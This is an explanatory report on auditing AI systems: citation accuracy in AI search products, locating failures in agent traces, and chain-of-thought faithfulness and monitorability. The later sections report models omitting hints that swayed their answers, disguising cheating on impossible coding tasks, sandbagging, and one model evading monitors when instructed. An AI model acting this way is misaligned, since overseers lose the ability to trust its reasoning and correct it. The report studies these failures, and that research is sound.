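With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 30.2% over the four subjects, compared with 60.0% without it. For GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages combine error rates counted per claim with others counted per whole reply. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%), and Opus also did slightly worse with search on programming.

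The next table separates the two failures for questions about research papers. Fan and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported when its source does not exist, so the third column is the fourth minus the second.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source does not support the claim | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
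| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the missing sources from both models' answers. However, almost half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real source that did not support them, partly because more of its claims now had a real source. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that Opus cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Opus may therefore have done better partly because it chose pages it could read.

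The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of verdicts about whether a source existed but only 88% of verdicts about its content, so the figures in the third column are less certain than those in the second. The benchmark deliberately favours obscure subjects, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often Opus misleads people who ask everyday questions.

Fan and colleagues treat a quotation found in the cited source as evidence that the model drew on that source. A matching quotation is better evidence than a matching paraphrase, but it does not rule out post-rationalization.

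Newer models have not removed the problem of missing sources. In Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), James Agresti reports a test of four paid chatbots by Just Facts, the research institute that he heads. The products were ChatGPT Plus 5.5, Gemini Pro 3.1, SuperGrok 4.3 and Claude Pro with Opus 4.7. Just Facts gave each one 100 multiple-choice questions on American politics and asked for the web addresses of the sources it had used. The chatbots supplied 419 links:

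| What the link led to | Links |
|---|---|
| A page that does not exist | 104 |
| A page that does not answer the question | 77 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 18 |
| A page that contradicts the chatbot's answer | 15 |
| A page whose content Just Facts judged false | 13 |
| A valid source | 192 (46%) |

The 13 pages judged false may still have supported the chatbots' answers. If all of them did, the share of supporting links would be 49%.

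The chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly (82%), so many right answers must have had bad links. Agresti suspects that the chatbots relied on sources they did not cite, including Wikipedia, Reddit and Just Facts itself. He has some evidence that they used Just Facts, because the institute's name appeared in the "thinking" text that ChatGPT and Grok displayed, and many of the questions were already online. The models could also have answered from parametric memory.

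The missing pages are among the few audit results that help show whether a cited source influenced an answer. A page that never existed cannot have contributed to one, so a link to it cannot be a faithful citation. Agresti found no trace of 86 of the 104 missing pages in the Internet Archive or on Google. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model may read a real page and then garble its address.

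Just Facts wrote the questions, decided which answers were correct and graded the sources itself. Its verdicts on whether a political source is false are much more open to dispute than its count of dead links. It fixed its plan before the test and published the questions, replies and grades, so others can repeat the grading. Putting 100 questions in one file may also have encouraged invented web addresses, because a chatbot may answer many of the questions from memory instead of searching for each.

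In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues compared ordinary AI search products with "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems, and many statements in the deep research reports had no support in the sources listed.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

| Audit | Date of test | Products | What counts as a failure | Out of | Failure rate |
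|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | February 2025 | 8 search tools | wrong identification of an article | 1,600 queries | over 60% |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 free assistants | any significant problem | over 3,000 answers | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 free assistants | serious sourcing problem | over 3,000 answers | 31% |
| HalluHard | published 2026 | Opus 4.5 with search | missing source or unsupported claim; invented code | up to 4,500 claims and 600 programming replies | 30% |
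| Stanford | February 2026 | 6 chatbots | wrong multiple-choice answer | 12,600 answers | 12% |
| Forum AI | published May 2026 | 4 chatbots | factual error in an answer about elections | election answers, from a set of over 3,100 questions | 36% |
| Just Facts | published August 2026 | 4 paid chatbots | missing, unhelpful or false source | 419 links | 54% |

The fault rate found in an audit can be several times higher if auditors count answers with at least one faulty link rather than individual links. If 10% of links are faulty, each answer has five links and the faults are independent, about 41% of answers will contain at least one faulty link.

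The tasks differ just as much. In February 2025, Grok 3 was wrong on 94% of the Tow Center's queries, which asked for an article's exact details and web address. A year later, Grok 4 was right on 95% of the Stanford questions, which asked for a choice between given options. Grok may have improved enormously, but scores on such different tasks can't establish that. Just Facts picked questions meant to draw out political falsehoods.

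Comparisons within an audit are safer, provided the gaps are large enough, because the products are tested on the same questions by the same graders. In the Just Facts test, 57% of ChatGPT's links were valid, compared with 49% of Gemini's, 44% of Claude's and 32% of Grok's. Each figure is based on about 100 links and has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

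### Whether readers open the links

Links protect readers from these errors only if people click them, and few do. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others.

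Citations can nevertheless make an answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations reported less trust. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

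The BBC similarly warns, in a passage quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. According to surveys cited by Stanford HAI, about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have come across information there that they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. These figures reflect respondents' own impressions, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

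The airline's customer on day 45 might likewise accept a wrong refusal because it links to the policy. She would notice a dead link when she clicked it, but if the page is real, she has to read it to discover that it does not support the answer.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

An audit shows how a product responded to particular questions on particular days. The company may later replace the model, the search index or the hidden instructions without telling anyone, and the web pages the product retrieves change too, so it helps if auditors record exactly what they tested. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which covers questions about American elections, lists the versions of the six models tested and draws on 400 responses from each.

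Repeating an audit can show that results have changed, but it doesn't always show why. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests how often chatbots repeat false claims from the news. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January round tested 11 products, up from ten, on ten current false claims. Because the claims change between rounds, differences in their difficulty may explain some of the rise and fall.

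Keeping the same questions avoids this problem but creates others. Once auditors publish their questions, a company can correct those answers without improving the rest. After NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to chatbots and search engines, one company said that some of its answers had changed. Auditors' own articles can also change the answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims just before it published its articles on them, and some wrong answers had become right a few days later. The chatbots may have found the new articles, or other outlets may have corrected the claims.

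A chatbot may also answer the same question differently when nothing has changed. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, one of two independent runs will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$). The Tow Center ran each query once, which is enough to estimate an average over 200 excerpts but gives little information about any one of them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the responses to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated rules as current, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer that it had given before. Repeating questions daily can distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation, especially if the auditor also asks each question several times on the same day.

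Outsiders usually can't rerun a test on a version of a search product that the company has withdrawn. A linked page may also change within days, so someone who opens it later could be judging a different text. Auditors who want others to be able to check their grades have to save the full answers and copies of the linked pages on the day of the test.

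## Finding the wrong step in an agent's trace

Outside auditors of AI search products see only answers and links. The operator of an agent can usually also read its trace. Suppose the airline's refund agent handles the request from the customer on day 45 and leaves this record:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's message | She wants a refund, and mentions that a friend had only 30 days to ask for one |
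| 2 | Retrieves the refund policy | "Customers may request a refund within 90 days of purchase" |
| 3 | Writes a note: "The policy allows 30 days" | |
| 4 | Looks up the booking | Bought on 3 March |
| 5 | Counts the days since the purchase | 45 |
| 6 | Searches the policy for exceptions | None applies |
| 7 | Closes the request as refused | Status: refused |
| 8 | Emails the customer, citing the policy | Sent |

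The refusal at step 7 is wrong because the agent misread the policy at step 3. Steps 4 to 6 are correct and every tool worked, so software that looks for error messages would find none.

### What a trace contains

Real traces are much longer. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 of them in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what software does. OpenTelemetry divides a run into *spans*, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, with its time, input, output and any error message. Traces of agents that searched the web to answer questions averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million, while GPT-4.1 could read one million at once.

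Operators can also log less than this. If the airline logged only actions that change something, it would have steps 7 and 8, and could tell when the agent refused the request but not why. If it also logged tool calls and their results, it could see that the agent had retrieved a 90-day policy and then refused a request made on day 45. To find where the agent changed 90 days to 30, the airline would also need to log the model's own text.

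In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed kind of record, which they call *execution provenance*. This record also includes how the entries relate to one another, for instance that the count at step 5 used the date from step 4. They found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain of these relations.

### Which step was decisive?

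Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results from replacing a mistake at step $t$ with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones to fit. The decisive error is at step

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

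It is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the refund case, either correcting step 3 or approving the refund at step 7 would have done this, but step 3 comes first.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the one that puts the goal out of reach. Step 3 doesn't qualify, because the agent could still have reread the policy at step 6. Step 7 qualifies if a refusal is final, but if the airline's staff can reopen the case, the run has no decisive step. Step 3 is more useful to a developer fixing the agent, while step 7 shows where the airline could still have stopped the refusal.

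### Testing a step by replaying the run

To test whether a step was decisive, researchers reset the agent's environment to just before that step, substitute a better action, and let the same agent continue. They normally do this in a simulated environment because some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

One replay proves little, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, using agents that paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. When the researchers returned to a random step of a failed run and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. A useless correction tried once would therefore have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time.

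They allow for this by subtracting the success rate of a placebo, which is the agent's original action repeated at the same step. The agent continues five times after each action. If it succeeds $n_{\text{new}}$ times after the proposed replacement and $n_{\text{old}}$ times after the original action, the score in percentage points is

$$100 \times \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{5}.$$

If the refund agent approves the request in four of five runs with the corrected note in step 3, and in one of five with the original note, the correction scores 60 percentage points.

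Five runs of each kind are still too few to judge a single correction. If the true success rates are near one half, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 32 points, and a margin of error of ten points would require about 190 runs of each kind. Canale and Soulis therefore draw their conclusions from averages over 62 failures.

In one of those failures, the automatic check found fault only with the agent's email to the customer, at step 43 of 44. Repeating the faulty email led to success in one of five runs. Starting one step earlier, so that the agent had to rewrite the email, led to success in three of five, so the original failure was partly bad luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for this randomness by letting the agent choose again at the suspected step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, but its validation used only artificial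 examples.

Replay also assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that determined which tool calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. Researchers therefore need to compare the copies with the original run as well as with one another. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), only 70 of 94 recorded programming runs replayed exactly,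 because some commands print random values.

### How well models find the step

Replaying every step of every failure takes a lot of computation, so most benchmarks test whether a model can find the faulty step by reading the trace. Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used one, Who&When, from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion. In the main tests, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time with the best method for agents, and the faulty step 14.2% of the time with the best method for steps. Random guessing would have found the step 11.6% of the time, averaged in the same way.

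TRAIL requires models to find every error in a trace, including minor ones. Four annotators with experience in software debugging marked 841 errors, of which 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in the web-search traces and 5% in the programming traces. For location alone, the figures were 55% and 24%. A model could do well on TRAIL without being able to tell which error caused the failure.

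Results on Who&When have since improved. Naagarajan and Streif give the best published step accuracies as 52% for the benchmark's automatically designed systems, whose runs have at most ten steps, and 28% for its hand-built system, whose runs can exceed 100. Specialised methods achieved these accuracies, and prompting a newer model is not enough by itself. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read traces one step at a time and averaged between 16% and 32% across tests on Who&When and a later benchmark, TraceElephant.

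Human labelling is too slow for very large collections of traces. Who&When Pro has 12,326 traces with deliberately inserted errors, so its builders know where each error is. But inserting an error can leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these traces from an agent that plays text-based games. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of them, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was almost always right. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

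Xu and Gao also compared inserted errors with natural ones in another benchmark, AFTraj. Its test set has 108 inserted errors and 55 that agents made themselves. The table shows the share of errors each method located.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that reads one turn at a time | 66% | 20% |
| Probe on a model's internal states | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
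| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

The trained classifiers in the first two rows seem to have learned to recognize inserted errors, which is little help to an airline that needs to find the errors its agent makes on its own. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, though, because all the programming failures contained inserted errors and most of the natural errors came from other tasks.

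Labels can be predictable even when every failure is natural. Naagarajan and Streif studied simulated airline and shop agents, which often fail by giving up. Such a run has no step that puts the goal out of reach, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. In groups of runs where this kind of failure dominated, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tested. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

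ReplayRCA uses no labels. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Its score is the gain over the placebo. The benchmark discards free-text explanations in the replacement, so the model can't write the agent a note with the answer. In the refund case, the model could have the agent fetch the policy again or approve the refund at step 7. A successful repair therefore shows that the run could still have succeeded from that step, but not that the original mistake happened there.

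Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, a gain of 51 points. Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon gained 48, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 43, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All 13 models were unsuccessful on the same five of the 62 failures. Some corrections made things worse. In the run with the faulty email, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund that was already correct, and all five continuations failed.

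### Detecting a failure, locating it and explaining it

In all these benchmarks, the model is told that the run failed or asked where the error is. An operator with thousands of runs a day first has to find the failures, and a mistaken refusal that is polite and fluent looks much like a correct one. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each run had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Its stated probabilities ranked failed runs no better than chance. Ranking runs by their number of steps placed a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time. The best single signal, how far the agent's internal state strayed from its state in successful runs, did so 79% of the time.

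That is still too inaccurate for automatic decisions when failures are rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, about a quarter of alerts would be real failures if 5% of all runs fail. If only 1% of runs fail, 6% of alerts would be real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a signal to choose which runs people review first.

Knowing that a run failed can also make the run easier to repair. Canale and Soulis had four models watch the same 62 failing runs as they unfolded, without knowing the outcome, and intervene at most once. Three did about as well as they had with the finished trace, but GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45 points to 31. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

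A model that correctly points to step 3 might still explain the failure wrongly, for example by claiming that the policy was ambiguous, which would lead the airline to rewrite a clear document. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) grades explanations separately from locations. GPT-5.1 compares each explanation with the human annotators' and scores it from 1 to 10 on points such as whether it fits the trace and whether the proposed remedy is reasonable. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. In TRAIL, by contrast, the models often found the right place but not the right type, perhaps because they had more than 20 types to choose from and most traces contained several errors.

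Reviewers may agree on an explanation and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose they conclude that the refund agent failed because it didn't double-check the policy. If the agent rarely double-checks in successful runs either, that omission explains little. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to this problem in MAST, an earlier catalogue of failure types, which found that failures to verify are also frequent in successful runs. They argue that a label based on reading a finished trace can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

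### Checking the agent's final report

An auditor can start with the agent's final report and work backward. Suppose the agent emails the customer at step 8 to say that she bought her ticket 45 days ago, that the policy allows refunds for 30 days, that it found no exception and that it has closed her request. The auditor splits the email into claims, as in the support scores for cited answers, and looks for a tool result that supports each one. Steps 4 and 5 support the 45 days, step 6 supports the lack of an exception, and step 7 confirms that the request is closed, but the policy retrieved at step 2 contradicts the 30-day limit.

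The agent's note at step 3 matches the 30 days, but the auditor must not count the agent's earlier statements as evidence for its later ones. Claims about the agent's work also need a different kind of evidence from claims about the world. If the agent had skipped step 6, its statement that it had looked for exceptions would be false even if the policy contained none.

In a long session, finding the right entry for each claim takes a lot of work. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that tries to do this automatically, which they tested with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works in three stages:

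1. It copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into *trace records*, using fixed rules.
2. A second AI agent groups these into *evidence nodes*, such as a command together with its output, and then into phases of work, such as inspecting data or testing a change. Files, tables and plots get their own nodes.
3. The second agent draws labelled links between the nodes. For example, a command "uses" a file, a test checks a change, and a result "supports" a claim.

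A reviewer can then click on a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the files, actions and checks behind it. In one example, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the first version passed its tests, Codex checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the trace showed which test covered which behaviour. In the other example, a reviewer could trace claims about daily air pollution back through a plot and summary tables to the original data. The trace also included a script that had failed and been repaired.

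These two worked examples are the only evidence for LEDGER. Kim and colleagues did not run a controlled trial, such as one comparing how many mistakes reviewers find in the same flawed sessions with and without the graph. They also warn that the links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, because a model draws them. In the refund case, the model might wrongly link the policy to the 30-day claim as support, and a reviewer who trusted the graph without opening the policy would miss the error.

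### Which text did the decision rest on?

Even a complete and unaltered trace of the refund case doesn't show where the 30 days came from. At step 3 the model had the 90-day policy and the customer's remark about her friend in its context. It may also have learned a 30-day limit from other airlines' websites during training, which the trace wouldn't record. The model would write the same note whether the number came from the remark or from training.

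To test whether the customer's remark contributed, the airline would have to restore the state before step 3, delete the remark and let the agent write its note again many times. If "30 days" appeared much less often, the remark had probably contributed, but if it appeared just as often, memory would be the more likely source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a test like this for every claim that an agent acted because of something in its history. Few researchers currently run such tests. When two AI models classified 41 papers on agent failures, one found only one paper in which researchers restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

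Where a claim appears to come from can affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with mathematics and logic problems that presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. The refund agent might therefore have questioned the 30-day figure if a tool had returned it, even though it accepted the figure in its own note.

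Replays also show only what the agent tends to do from that point, while the customer received the result of a single run. The agent's note is the only entry in that run's trace that cites a source for the 30 days, and the policy it cites allows 90.

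## How far an agent's stated reasoning explains its decisions

The refund agent's note, "The policy allows 30 days", is reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted. Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, the training rewards reasoning that leads to good results, whether or not it gives a complete account of how the model reached them.

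### Why monitors read the reasoning

An agent's actions alone often fit several explanations. An agent that refuses a valid refund may have misread the policy or obeyed an instruction hidden in a booking record, and its tool calls could look the same either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest flagship model, gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test. It would be hard to tell this from a lack of ability by looking only at the model's answers, but its reasoning might show the intention. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally.

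An agent's stated reasoning can omit what drove a decision, because the trace contains only the words the model wrote and not the computation in its layers that produced them. The model can also write a justification for a decision it would have made without that reasoning, much as it can attach a citation to an answer from memory.

### Planting a hint

To measure how often this happens, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download:

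1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The method follows Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for using hints, they used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

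Young found much higher rates. The table covers five kinds of hint, each included in 5,976 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The last column comes from a more lenient method that accepted any keyword match and sent only the remaining cases to three LLM judges.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and judges |
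|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question look like an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
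| *All five* | *10,276* | *69.7%* | *82.6%* |

Acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relationship to size. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A model might write, "The professor thinks it is B, but let me work it out", and then answer B. The lenient method counts this because it contains the keyword "professor", but a judge may decide that the reasoning does not depend on the hint. Qwen3.5 27B ranks first of the 12 models by the lenient method (98.9%) but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts (68.3%).

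Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model all contributed to the difference. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore specific to one set of hints and one way of grading.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, and on a hard question any change in the prompt can change the answer. His sixth manipulation, which reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens: it produced 186 switches, or 3% of runs. If chance caused as many switches under the "earlier conversation" hint, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in none of them, the acknowledgment rate for the remaining switches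 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. For the "unauthorized access" hint, which produced far more switches, the rate would rise only from 79% to 84%.

Using the keyword count, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognized, but the models may leave it out simply because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, a customer who receives only the agent's email learns much less than an operator who can read the reasoning.

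Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river A shorter than river B?"

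The experiment covers only influences the researchers know about. A model that mentions the professor may leave out something else that mattered as much. In the refund case, the agent's note does not mention the customer's remark about her friend, which may have worked as an accidental hint.

### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

In December 2025 OpenAI introduced tests with a less demanding standard, *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can use what it reads to predict some property of a model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why this does not require a complete account. A model may skip "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, and a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the working. But even complete reasoning does not help if the monitor cannot understand it.

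The tests are of three kinds:

| Kind | What the researchers do | What the monitor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Add a hint or make another controlled change | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with few valid solutions, such as one that requires a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result they can check independently, such as an impossible coding task that invites cheating | Whether the behaviour has the property, such as cheating |

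The monitor reads the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both, and always sees the input. OpenAI scores it by multiplying the share of positive cases that it catches by the share of negative cases that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that catches 90% and clears 99% scores 0.89.

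Intervention tests need a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. Then at least 60 of those 80 points, or three-quarters of the hinted answers in runs with the hint, are due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of these answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by this fraction and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of them to the hint would score 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. OpenAI's measure uses the same fraction.

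Even with 30 runs of each kind, a difference between them can arise by chance. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without. If a hint has no effect, about half the questions meet that criterion by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to compute the score. The change removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training, on a test where the model was supposed to give wrong answers on purpose. By then it had mostly stopped doing so, and its remaining errors were ordinary mistakes.

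OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better with access to a model's reasoning than with its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Google's DiffusionGemma is a partial exception, since *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, although it wrote less.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap shrank on most tests but not all. On a health test with a planted patient opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion, much as in the hint experiments. On an impossible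 coding task, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting around the rules.

Astra's final answers mentioned the planted information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's on some tests. Monitors given only actions and answers also did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given everything generally did worse.

Astra's reasoning is probably shorter because it needs it less. With reasoning switched off, it could complete many more tasks than earlier models, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. It can also control the form of its reasoning better. When OpenAI gave instructions such as writing only in lowercase, GPT-5.5 followed them in 1.7% of reasoning texts of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.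 OpenAI considers this a warning sign because reasoning is weaker evidence when a model can shape it at will. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compared 12 models, found that the relationship between such control and monitorability depends on the instruction and the test. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in trials, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors.

Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is fairly sure that changes to the model's architecture did not cause its greater control over its reasoning. Outside experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worry more about later models, because they fear that other companies will extend the looped design until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

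The company also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra may have committed fewer violations, or the monitor may have missed more of them. Missed violations would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught severe violations less than half as reliably in Astra's runs as in Sol's. That seems unlikely, because the monitor also had access to the actions, and OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually recognizable without the reasoning. Astra may also have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI checked for this by excluding runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, but this check is weaker because Astra may not mention that in its reasoning either.

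### Hiding the reasoning from graders

An automated grader that penalized suspicious reasoning during reinforcement learning might teach a model to stop cheating, but it might also teach the model to cheat without writing about it, leaving less evidence for a monitor to find. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

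OpenAI has not always kept to this. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI analyzed the consequences and found no clear damage to monitorability. Redwood, an outside research group, mostly agrees with that analysis.

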